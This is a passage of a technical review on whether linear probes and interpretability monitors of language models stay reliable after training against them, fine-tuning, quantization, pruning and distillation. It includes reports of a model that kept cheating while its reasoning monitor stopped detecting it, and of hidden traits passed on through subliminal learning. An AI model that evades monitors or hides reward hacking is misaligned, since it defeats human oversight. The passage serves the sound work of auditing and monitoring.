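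An auditor therefore needs behavioural tests alongside the probe, and a fresh probe's AUC on the kind of situation under audit.

### The dispute over training on these signals

Many safety researchers think developers should not train a model to lower a probe's score at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against it in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts works against interpretability, because it selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

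In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on what they learn by looking inside it, because they rely on that information to find out when the model misbehaves. He draws on an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning, and the model lost reward when the monitor detected signs of cheating. This helped at first, but with more training the model continued to cheat and the monitor stopped detecting it.

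That experiment used a language model to monitor written reasoning, so it is indirect evidence about probes. The frozen-probe result is more direct, and it supports the warning for the probe the model was trained against. The fresh-probe results are evidence against the stronger claim that developers lose the ability to see what is going on. However, they come from short runs with small adapters, and the study does not show what stronger optimisation would do.

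The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that training models to lower a probe's score is a reasonable subject for research, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* endorses his call for more evidence. He thinks all training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that experiments should determine whether internal signals are worse stand-ins than outputs. Some goals may be easier to specify using internal signals, such as ensuring that a model does not behave well only because it knows it is being observed. Nanda does not claim that using the technique on the most capable models would be good on balance.

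Nanda also guessed that a developer who trains against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one afterwards. Refitting the probe throughout training seemed more dangerous, because it was likely to produce models that no simple probe can read. The experiments bear out the first guess, and the evidence so far on the second is mildly reassuring. Continuously updating the probe lowered the fresh-probe AUC by at most 0.03 in the main test. When the researchers discarded the probe and fitted a new one after every step, the AUC fell by at most 0.04, though some later layers became harder to read.

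Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the warning for today's language models and defends such training only for systems modelled on the brain, in which one part holds beliefs and another holds desires. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so it doesn't directly change the beliefs. When a language model is trained against a probe, by contrast, the loss changes the same layers that produce the hidden states. Byrnes later added that even the brain-like design could reinforce undetected deception if it arose by chance, and considers the idea worth studying but doesn't expect it to be a complete solution.

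The argument became more practical in 2026 because Goodfire, an interpretability company, began to develop such methods commercially. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) describes the company's proposal to split a training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply, but leaves open whether this avoids the usual objection. By July, Goodfire was offering a training platform in private beta and had used it to reproduce a method that uses probe scores as rewards, according to *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026). That essay argues that the real danger is training on every reliable detection method at once, which would leave none to check the model with. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also argues for being more open to training on stand-ins for good behaviour, while accepting that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

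### What each side would need a developer to disclose

If Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky are right, an auditor can no longer trust a probe that has influenced training, and needs to know about every such probe. Mowshowitz argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model puts some pressure on that monitor. By that standard, a developer should also list probes that influenced training indirectly, such as those used to filter training data or choose between checkpoints. An auditor's own probe also becomes part of training if it flags a model and the developer retrains the model until the score falls, even though no gradient passes through the probe.

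On Nanda's position, an auditor would need more detail about each probe, because the open questions depend on how the developer used it: whether its error reached the backbone, whether it stayed frozen, how often the developer refitted it, and what fresh probes scored before and after. The auditor would also need more than the first version of the probe. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, the updated linear probe could end up nearly at right angles to the initial one, so the first version alone would be a poor record of what the model was trained against. For Byrnes, the decisive fact would be which weights the probe's signal could change.

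If a developer trains against every available detection method, an auditor has no independent check left. The list of detectors used in training can't show on its own whether this has happened, so the auditor would also need a list of the detectors that the developer kept out of training.

A developer may also get such a list wrong by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to a training signal. One technical error went unnoticed for a long time and affected several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a small number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, and Anthropic reported it in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. A similar mistake could also let a probe's score reach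 the loss.

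## Whether a saved probe still works after later updates

A saved probe is a direction and a constant that a researcher fitted to one version of a model. Developers usually keep updating the model afterward, by fine-tuning it or compressing it to lower its running costs. These updates may change the hidden states the probe is applied to, while its direction and constant stay the same. Hidden states can change a lot without changing any of the model's outputs.

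### The same outputs in different coordinates

Suppose one layer produces the hidden state h, and the next layer begins by multiplying h by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix A, change the earlier weights so that they produce Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

which is what it computed before, so every output stays the same for every input. But a saved probe with weights w now gives the score

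w·(Ah) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b

Suppose an update changes a model's activations from h to Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A saved probe with weights w then gives the score that a different probe, Aᵀw, would have given on the old model. The updated model still contains the information the saved probe used to read, because a new probe with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w gives exactly the old scores.

The argument assumes that the weights before h can absorb A and that everything that reads h starts with a linear map. Transformers allow less freedom than this because each layer's residual connection adds the layer's input, unchanged, to its update. A layer therefore cannot undo A by itself. The same A must apply from the token embeddings to the output head, with A⁻¹ in every matrix that reads the state and A in every matrix that writes to it.

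Most current models also normalise the state before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides h by a multiple of its length. The next layer can undo A after this step only if A changes the length of every vector by the same factor, so A must be a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a uniform stretch. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, which further limits A to rotations and reflections that map the direction (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its opposite. An enormous number of rotations remain possible, and no behavioural test can detect any of them.

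For example, suppose each hidden state has two entries, with every harmful request at (1, 0) and every harmless one at (−1, 0). The saved probe is w = (1, 0) with b = 0. If a later update rotates the states by an angle θ, the two classes move to (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, −sin θ), and the gap between the probe's scores for the two classes shrinks from 2 to 2·cos θ.

| Rotation | Saved probe's scores | Class separation | Saved probe's AUC | Fresh probe's scores |
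|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and −1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1 and −1 |
| 30° | 0.87 and −0.87 | 87% | 1.0 | 1 and −1 |
| 90° | 0 and 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 1 and −1 |

At 30°, the saved probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, but an operator who had set the alarm threshold at 0.9 would now miss all the harmful requests.

This is drift, because the representation has moved but a fresh probe can still separate the classes. An update that set the first entry of every state to zero would be erasure, because both classes would end up at (0, 0) and no probe could separate them. A saved probe fails either way, so an auditor needs a fresh probe to tell drift from erasure. When Dingeto fine-tuned a RECAP model without its heads, fresh probes could not recover most of the designated content either, so the fine-tuning had erased it.

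### Twelve updates to two models

Real fine-tuning changes outputs as well, so it can stretch, shift or collapse directions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured the effect on saved probes by fitting linear probes to the open models Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applying them unchanged after twelve kinds of update.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight, for instance, can take only 16 values. Six used LoRA adapters, which add the product UV of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. At Duan's setting, the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Duan trained three adapters, on general instructions, on refusals and on removing personal information, and ran each once as a separate part and once merged into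 W. The twelfth update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits. Duan used it only for refusals.

Of the four monitors, one detected harmful requests, one personal information and one high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. With six layers and five probes per layer, the design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520, because three kinds of quantized checkpoint were not publicly available for Gemma.

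| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells whether they were kept separate or merged, so the damage came from the weight change, not from how the adapter was served. The higher QLoRA figure comes from a refusal adapter alone, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data, so the data may explain some of the difference. Many cells also share a model, an adapter and a test set, which makes the percentages less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells.

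Duan's probes usually failed because of drift. In 42 cells Duan checked, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Results for another model, OLMo-3, are consistent with this. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that fresh probes on a truth task made fewer errors after post-training than on the base model, regardless of the number of training labels.

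The loss in AUC depended nearly as much on the monitor as on the update. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Training on refusals therefore did little harm to the monitor most closely related to them. The personal-information monitor started with the lowest median AUC, 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly retrained how the model handles such information. Duan also suggests that small details of a text may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces easily. The high-stakes monitor used artificial templates, so its rate may not hold for real requests.

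Small changes in AUC could hide larger practical losses. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with hundreds of probes may not want to retest them all after every update. Duan therefore trained models to predict the change in AUC from facts available beforehand, such as the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes. Duan compared these models with lookup tables of past averages, such as the average change for the same layer and update.

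On a type of update absent from the training data, the best learned predictor's output had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, against 0.58 for the best lookup table. The learned predictors also did better on unseen individual updates and unseen monitors. On an unseen language model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gap than the margin Duan had set in advance. The experiment included only two language models, which gave the predictors little to learn from. A developer who could recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the learned ranking than by following the lookup table. The predictor can set the order of the tests but, as Duan notes, cannot replace them. Its inputs come from the old model and probe, so an outside auditor would need the developer's records to use it.

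### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A working monitor depends on a threshold, which AUC does not take into account. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each harmfulness probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then replaced the model with a later public version. They tested 18 combinations of update and dataset. Every probe still worked by Duan's AUC criteria.

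The worst case was the update from the base Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version. AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, but the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15%. A modest shift in scores can cause such a rise. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but puts 15% of harmless prompts over the threshold.

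The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations. In another, an update to Mistral's instruction-following model, scores fell instead, and the probe's detection rate dropped from 74% to 37% while AUC stayed almost unchanged at 0.97 to 0.98. The same kind of shift caused the frozen probes to fail in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where harmful replies crossed the decision boundary but remained separable from harmless ones.

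Nine of the ten increases came from updates that started with a base model, possibly because such updates change a probe's direction more than later ones do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in OLMo models. Between successive stages of post-training, the cosine similarity of a probe's directions was at least 0.998. Between the base model and the post-trained versions, it was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. In the two-dimensional example, 0.72 would be a rotation of 44°. But Shire and Kim also changed the dataset and the prompt format between their two groups of updates, and they warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update.

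Even brief fine-tuning can make a probe's threshold unreliable. After 25 steps of LoRA training on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. However, none of Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs failed Duan's AUC criteria, averaged over probes, at the layer they would have deployed. Their probes averaged the hidden states over many tokens and used the layer with the best held-out AUC on the old model. Duan read only the last token and weighted six fixed layers equally, including some that a developer might not choose. These differences may explain why Duan found large AUC drops much more often, though neither paper tests this.

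A probe's threshold is easy to repair after an update. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. On new harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This repair requires neither the old model nor any harmful examples, but it cannot help a probe that no longer reliably scores harmful prompts above harmless ones.

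### What realignment needs

To repair the ranking without labels, an auditor can map the new hidden states back to the old ones. The auditor runs the same texts x_i through both models at the same layer and position, then finds the matrix M and vector c that minimise

Σ_i ‖M·h_new(x_i) + c − h_old(x_i)‖²

The saved probe then reads M·h_new + c in place of h_new. Its score can also be written as

(Mᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

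A realigned probe is therefore a linear probe on the new model. If it works, the content is still linearly decodable in that model. The realigned probe can do no better than the best linear probe fitted directly to the new model.

Duan tried this on 216 cells. No repair was needed in 105, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better. For personal information, updates had lowered AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realigned probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that old and new hidden states came from different texts, the map made the probe worse.

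Dingeto found much more severe drift in small models that were still training. Within 1,500 further steps, saved probes fell to near chance in all three runs. Probes moved between models trained from different random seeds also detected no signal in any of the six pairs. In all nine cases, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) fitted on about 7,000 pairs of hidden states restored the probes' original performance. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so this drift went beyond the output-preserving rotations in the derivation.

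All these repairs need h_old(x_i), the old model's hidden state for each text, which an auditor with only the saved probe and the new weights cannot compute. The saved probe can be realigned only if someone also kept the old checkpoint, or recorded its hidden states along with the exact texts, layer, token positions and prompt format. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, an unconstrained affine map has 4,097 unknowns per entry, so a developer would need to record more than 4,097 texts to determine it. At two bytes per number, 7,000 such hidden states take up 57 megabytes, while a checkpoint with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes.

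Fitting the map takes fewer texts if it can only rotate the hidden states. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations on 600 unlabelled sentences and used them to move probes among six models from four families, a bigger change than an update. Each probe was the direction from one class's average hidden state to the other's, such as from harmless to harmful. On three tasks whose labels depend only on the prompt, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the target model itself. For sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the model changes its answer to please the user, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of that loss came from the two models behaving differently on the same prompts, which no map between hidden states can correct.

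Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps. These matched the new hidden states to the old ones more closely, but the moved probes did worse, even with 20,000 sentences, because the maps shrank some of the directions the probes relied on. Dingeto found the opposite, that a rotation was not enough. The results may differ because Dingeto's probes had to identify particular words and story details, while Alpman and Altun's made broad two-way distinctions. A close fit on unlabelled text is poor evidence that a realigned probe works, so an auditor should test the probe on some labelled examples.

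Realignment can also leave the probe's threshold wrong, so the operator would have to reset it. When Shire and Kim realigned with a flexible map, AUC stayed about the same, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a rotation, it missed by that much in 13 cases.

If the original labelled texts survive, Alpman and Altun recommend fitting a fresh probe to the new model, which takes little compute and usually works better. The labelled texts are therefore more useful to an auditor than the probe. Old hidden states matter most when a developer has deleted those texts or cannot share them.

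### Probes built from distances

A developer can avoid the need for old hidden states by building a different kind of probe at the start. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖))

Here u is the hidden state of the text under examination and v is that of an anchor. With 300 anchors, each text is represented by 300 numbers, which the probe takes as input instead of the hidden state. Rotating u and v together or stretching both by the same factor does not change the angle between them, so the output-preserving changes derived above do not affect the probe. After an update, the auditor runs the anchor texts through the new model and needs only those texts and the probe from before the update.

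When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden states have the same number of entries, the probes performed at chance. Anchored probes transferred well between the same models. When they repeated part of Duan's test on two Qwen2.5 models, anchored probes that combined all layers held up better than ordinary ones under quantization, LoRA and QLoRA. Anchored probes can still fail when the content remains decodable. One for correct mathematical answers had an AUC of about 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. An auditor cannot convert an ordinary saved probe into an anchored one without the old model's hidden states, so a developer has to choose an anchored probe in advance or refit the probe before discarding the old model.

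### What compression does to finer features

Quantization barely affected Duan's probes, but each probe detects only one broad distinction. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small separate network, gives a more detailed view by expressing a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers call these directions features and try to work out what each one represents.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran a fixed autoencoder on the same text before and after rounding a model's weights to fewer bits. A feature counted as surviving if its activity before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

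| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Change in perplexity | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | +1.0% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | +2.3% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | +14.7% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | +71% | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | +371% | 12% | +46% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 19% of its active features fell below the threshold. The improvement is somewhat suspect because the unrounded model had a perplexity of 458, or 46 by a second method, and both are oddly high for such a model. Pythia gives cleaner evidence, since its perplexity rose 2% and 14% of its features fell below the threshold. Most of the affected features were degraded rather than lost, and at 7 bits none in either model had a correlation below 0.5. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, it ranges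 from 80% with a threshold of 0.80 to 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

Features that never became very active were the most vulnerable. This may be why harmfulness probes survived 4-bit quantization in Duan's first paper while so many features changed in the feature experiment, since a broad probe can draw on strong signals. The feature experiment also used plain rounding to the nearest value, which is cruder than several methods in the probe benchmark.

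Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, did similar damage. When Duan pruned each model until its perplexity roughly matched that of its 6-bit version, the ranking of features by vulnerability was almost the same for both methods, with a correlation of 0.98.

How many features survive pruning depends heavily on the method used. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the originals. After they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights, 21% of features had a match. With Wanda, which also factors in how active each weight's input is, 79% did. Rare features survived better than common ones. These figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating absolute survival rates, because two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different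 random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues also switched off individual features and found that those with the poorest matches affected the output about as much as those with the best, so an auditor cannot assume that pruning preserves the features that most affect the output.

An old autoencoder may still reconstruct a pruned model's hidden states well. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and found the original autoencoders only slightly worse than newly trained ones. Good reconstruction is a weak test, though, because it can persist even when the model can barely predict text. For Gemma 3 1B at the same level of pruning, Borobia and colleagues found that the original autoencoder missed only 2.4% of the variation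 in the hidden states, up from 1.1%, while the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000.

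## Distilling a model that had been probed

Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning change the weights of the model that the developer probed, while distillation can replace that model entirely. The developer trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher, and often deploys only the student because it costs less to run. If an auditor examined the teacher's hidden states, the developer may want to cite that audit as evidence about the student. How reasonable that is depends on what the student learned to imitate and which weights its training started from.

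### Outputs, hidden states or a probe's predictions

In the most common kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, p_T, with its own, p_S:

L_out = average over token positions of Σ_v p_T(v)·log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

In a version that takes less compute, the student trains with the ordinary next-token loss on text the teacher generated. In another, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. In both versions, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

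A developer with access to the teacher's internals can also train the student to match its hidden states:

L_hid = average over token positions of ‖P·h_S − h_T‖²

Here h_S and h_T are the student's and teacher's hidden states, and P is a matrix that converts one width to the other. The developer trains P along with the student and discards it afterwards, so P is an auxiliary component too. CODI uses a small-scale form of this method, matching a single hidden state just before the answer.

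The developer can instead fit a probe to the teacher and train the student to reproduce the probe's predictions. For a multiple-choice question with options c and correct answer y, Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, use

L_pred = α·Σ_c p_probe(c)·log(p_probe(c) / p_S(c)) − (1 − α)·log p_S(y)

where α sets how much the probe's predictions count relative to the correct answer.

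Only L_hid gives a direct reason to expect a teacher's probe to work on the student. If the match were perfect, P·h_S would equal h_T, so anyone who had kept P could use it as a realignment map to convert the teacher's probe into one for the student. In practice the match is imperfect, and minimizing squared error mostly favors the directions with the largest variance. Suppose the teacher's hidden states have a total variance of 100, of which the harmfulness direction accounts for 0.5. A student that reproduced everything except harmfulness would miss only 0.5% of the variance, but the converted harmfulness probe would be useless.

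### The limit on learning from outputs

The slope of L_out with respect to the student's score for token v is p_S(v) − p_T(v). If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the slope is −0.3, and the chain rule carries this correction back through the student's own layers. The teacher's layers and hidden states do not appear anywhere in the calculation. The finished student's weights are therefore a function of three things:

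θ_S = F(θ_0, D, p_T)

where θ_0 is the student's starting weights and D stands for the training texts, their order and any random choices.

Rotating teacher A's hidden states and adjusting its weight matrices to keep every output the same gives a second teacher, B. A and B supply the same p_T at every step, so the same training run produces identical student weights with either teacher. A harmfulness probe trained on A's hidden states may do no better than chance on B's. Training on A's outputs therefore cannot explain why A's probe would work on the student, because training on B's outputs would have given the same student.

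The argument also applies to content that a fresh probe could find. Suppose teacher A stores a user's nationality at layer 16 but its later layers don't use it, while teacher B gives identical outputs without storing the nationality. Both teachers again produce the same student. The RECAP models came close to this case, since altering their designated content hardly changed their behaviour. Training on such a teacher's outputs puts little pressure on a student to store that content.

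A student may still have what its teacher had. Two models that answer the same questions may need the same information, and each may learn to represent it. An internal property that does change the teacher's outputs can also influence the student. The argument also holds the student's starting weights, θ_0, fixed. If the developer instead starts each student from a copy of its teacher's weights, A and B give different students.

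### What a shared starting checkpoint adds

The importance of starting weights is clearest in subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. In the simplest demonstration, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*) gave a small digit-recognition network an auxiliary output head that they never trained on any task. They trained the teacher on handwritten digits through its main head. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's auxiliary head on random noise.

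The student never saw a digit or a label, yet it classified 75% of test digits correctly. A student with different initial weights scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. When Li and colleagues froze the student's backbone and trained only its second head, it scored 8.4%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in the original version of the experiment, matching just three auxiliary outputs gave an accuracy above 50%.

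A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Suppose both models start at θ_0 and the teacher takes one step on its task, which moves its weights by d = −η_T·∇L_task. Let J hold the derivatives of the second head's outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's second head then differs from the student's by about J·d, and a student step that reduces the squared difference is

Δθ = η·Jᵀ·J·d

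To first order, this step changes the student's loss on the digit task by

∇L_task·Δθ = −(η/η_T)·‖J·d‖²

which is never positive. Matching the second head therefore lowers the student's loss on digits or leaves it unchanged, although no digits entered the step. If the student starts somewhere else, the difference between the two models' weights is no longer a step on the task, and nothing guarantees the sign. Over many steps the effect is noisy, but Li and colleagues found that it stayed mostly positive and added up.

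The same thing happens in language models. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the new copy chose cats in 91% of replies, compared with 3% for a copy trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. They measured the gain in the probability the student gave to the teacher's favourite animal.

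| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. Tang and colleagues even found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

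Students that shared a starting point with the teacher had a less consistent advantage when they learned from its full probabilities on ordinary text. Words related to the biased teacher's favourite animal appeared among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they did for the untuned model, so even an unrelated student could learn the preference directly. Tang and colleagues then limited the loss to the teacher's top-ranked tokens and removed animal names. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not vanish, while transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter Pythia almost disappeared.

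Researchers still disagree about the mechanism of subliminal learning, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that a language-model student learns a direction in its hidden states that imitates the teacher's hidden instructions, but its experiments did not extend this explanation to the digit network. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, yet Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights.

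These experiments are consistent with the limit on outputs, because the teacher's preference must have altered the numbers it wrote. They tested whether behaviour carried over, not whether a teacher's probe would work on the student. A student can inherit a trait even when its training data looks clean, so if a teacher has an unwanted preference, an auditor has good reason to test its students, especially those that started from the same checkpoint as the teacher.

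### Base-model probes on DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama base models on 800,000 examples prepared with its large model R1. R1 is thus the teacher, and the base models are the starting checkpoints. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted harmfulness probes to four of these checkpoints and applied the probes unchanged to the distilled models.

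Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as a request to kill a Python process and a request to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data, and measured rotation by comparing the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one across the two models in each pair.

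| Starting checkpoint | Saved probe on the checkpoint (AUC) | Saved probe on the distilled model | Fresh probe on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

Tsatsos also tested the chat versions of the same four models. Their harmfulness directions had rotated by 17° to 34°, and AUC again changed little. The 38 control directions, built from labels such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

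AUC is not very sensitive to a 35° rotation. If scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the saved probe should keep cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the classes. For the distilled Llama model, that would lower AUC from the fresh probe's 0.930 to about 0.89. The saved probe reached 0.897, and in all four families it kept more of the separation than expected from the angle. Some of the rotation may therefore be in directions that do not affect the probe's scores.

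It is less clear whether these probes were worth keeping. On XSTest, the best classifier that used only the prompt's text had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. Tsatsos then tried OR-Bench, an independent collection in which harmless prompts sound dangerous. The text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes on the base models scored from 0.669 for Llama to 0.840, so Llama's hidden states added almost nothing. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts on the base models, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts. A probe can evidently keep its AUC through distillation and still mostly detect alarming language.

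All four probes were fitted to the student's starting checkpoint, and none to R1. The study therefore tests whether a saved probe still works after heavy fine-tuning, as Duan's experiments did after lighter fine-tuning. It does not show that an audit of R1 would hold for the distilled models. R1's hidden states are wider than theirs, so a probe fitted to R1 could not be used on the distilled models without realignment.

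Success after realignment would not show that distillation passed on the teacher's representation either. Alpman and Altun moved probes successfully between models from different families, neither of which had taught the other. To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher would have to compare a probe from the teacher with one from an equally capable model that had never taught the student.

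### Students with a different design

Coarse content can remain decodable in a student much smaller than its teacher. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, distilled the 410-million-parameter Pythia into narrower models and fitted fresh linear probes for six properties, such as whether a text is in French, is about sports or contains code. The smallest student's hidden states had 128 entries, compared with the teacher's 1,024. Probe accuracy changed by an average of 1.3 points, and the largest fall was from 96.5% to 94.1%, for sports. Sarkar and Deka describe this student as compressed 81-fold, but their parameter counts, 405 million and 18 million, give a factor of about 22.

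Their theory predicts that most of the teacher's finer features could not fit. If each feature is inactive a fraction s of the time, a hidden state with d entries can hold at most about

d·g(s), where g(s) = 1 / ((1 − s)·ln(1 / (1 − s)))

At the measured s of 0.992, g is about 27, so the formula predicts that 128 entries hold 3,446 of the 28,665 features that a sparse autoencoder found in the teacher, a loss of 88%. Sarkar and Deka did not look for individual features in the student, so this prediction has not been checked directly.

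The probing result is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, because the six properties are easy to recognise from vocabulary and the experiment had no text-only baseline. Almost any language model might pass the same test, including one that was never distilled from this teacher. A probe for something subtler, such as whether the model believes its own statement, depends on detail that a narrow student may lose.

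A student model may use different components from its teacher to solve the same problem. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer distilled version, DistilGPT2. Both models could continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. GPT-2 assigned the correct next number about 450 times the probability of a repeat of the last one, and DistilGPT2 about 43 times. Haskins and Adams replaced the output of individual attention heads with averages from scrambled prompts and measured how far the logarithm of this ratio fell in each model.

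| What the head does | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | 28% | no such head found |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carries the numbers to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Attends to the last number to find its successor | 35% | 78% |

The student had dropped one of the teacher's functions and depended much more on each of those it kept. It also seemed to combine the work of the teacher's feed-forward layers 9 and 10 in its own layer 4. An auditor who had shown that GPT-2 could work without its number-detecting head would be wrong to assume the same of the student.

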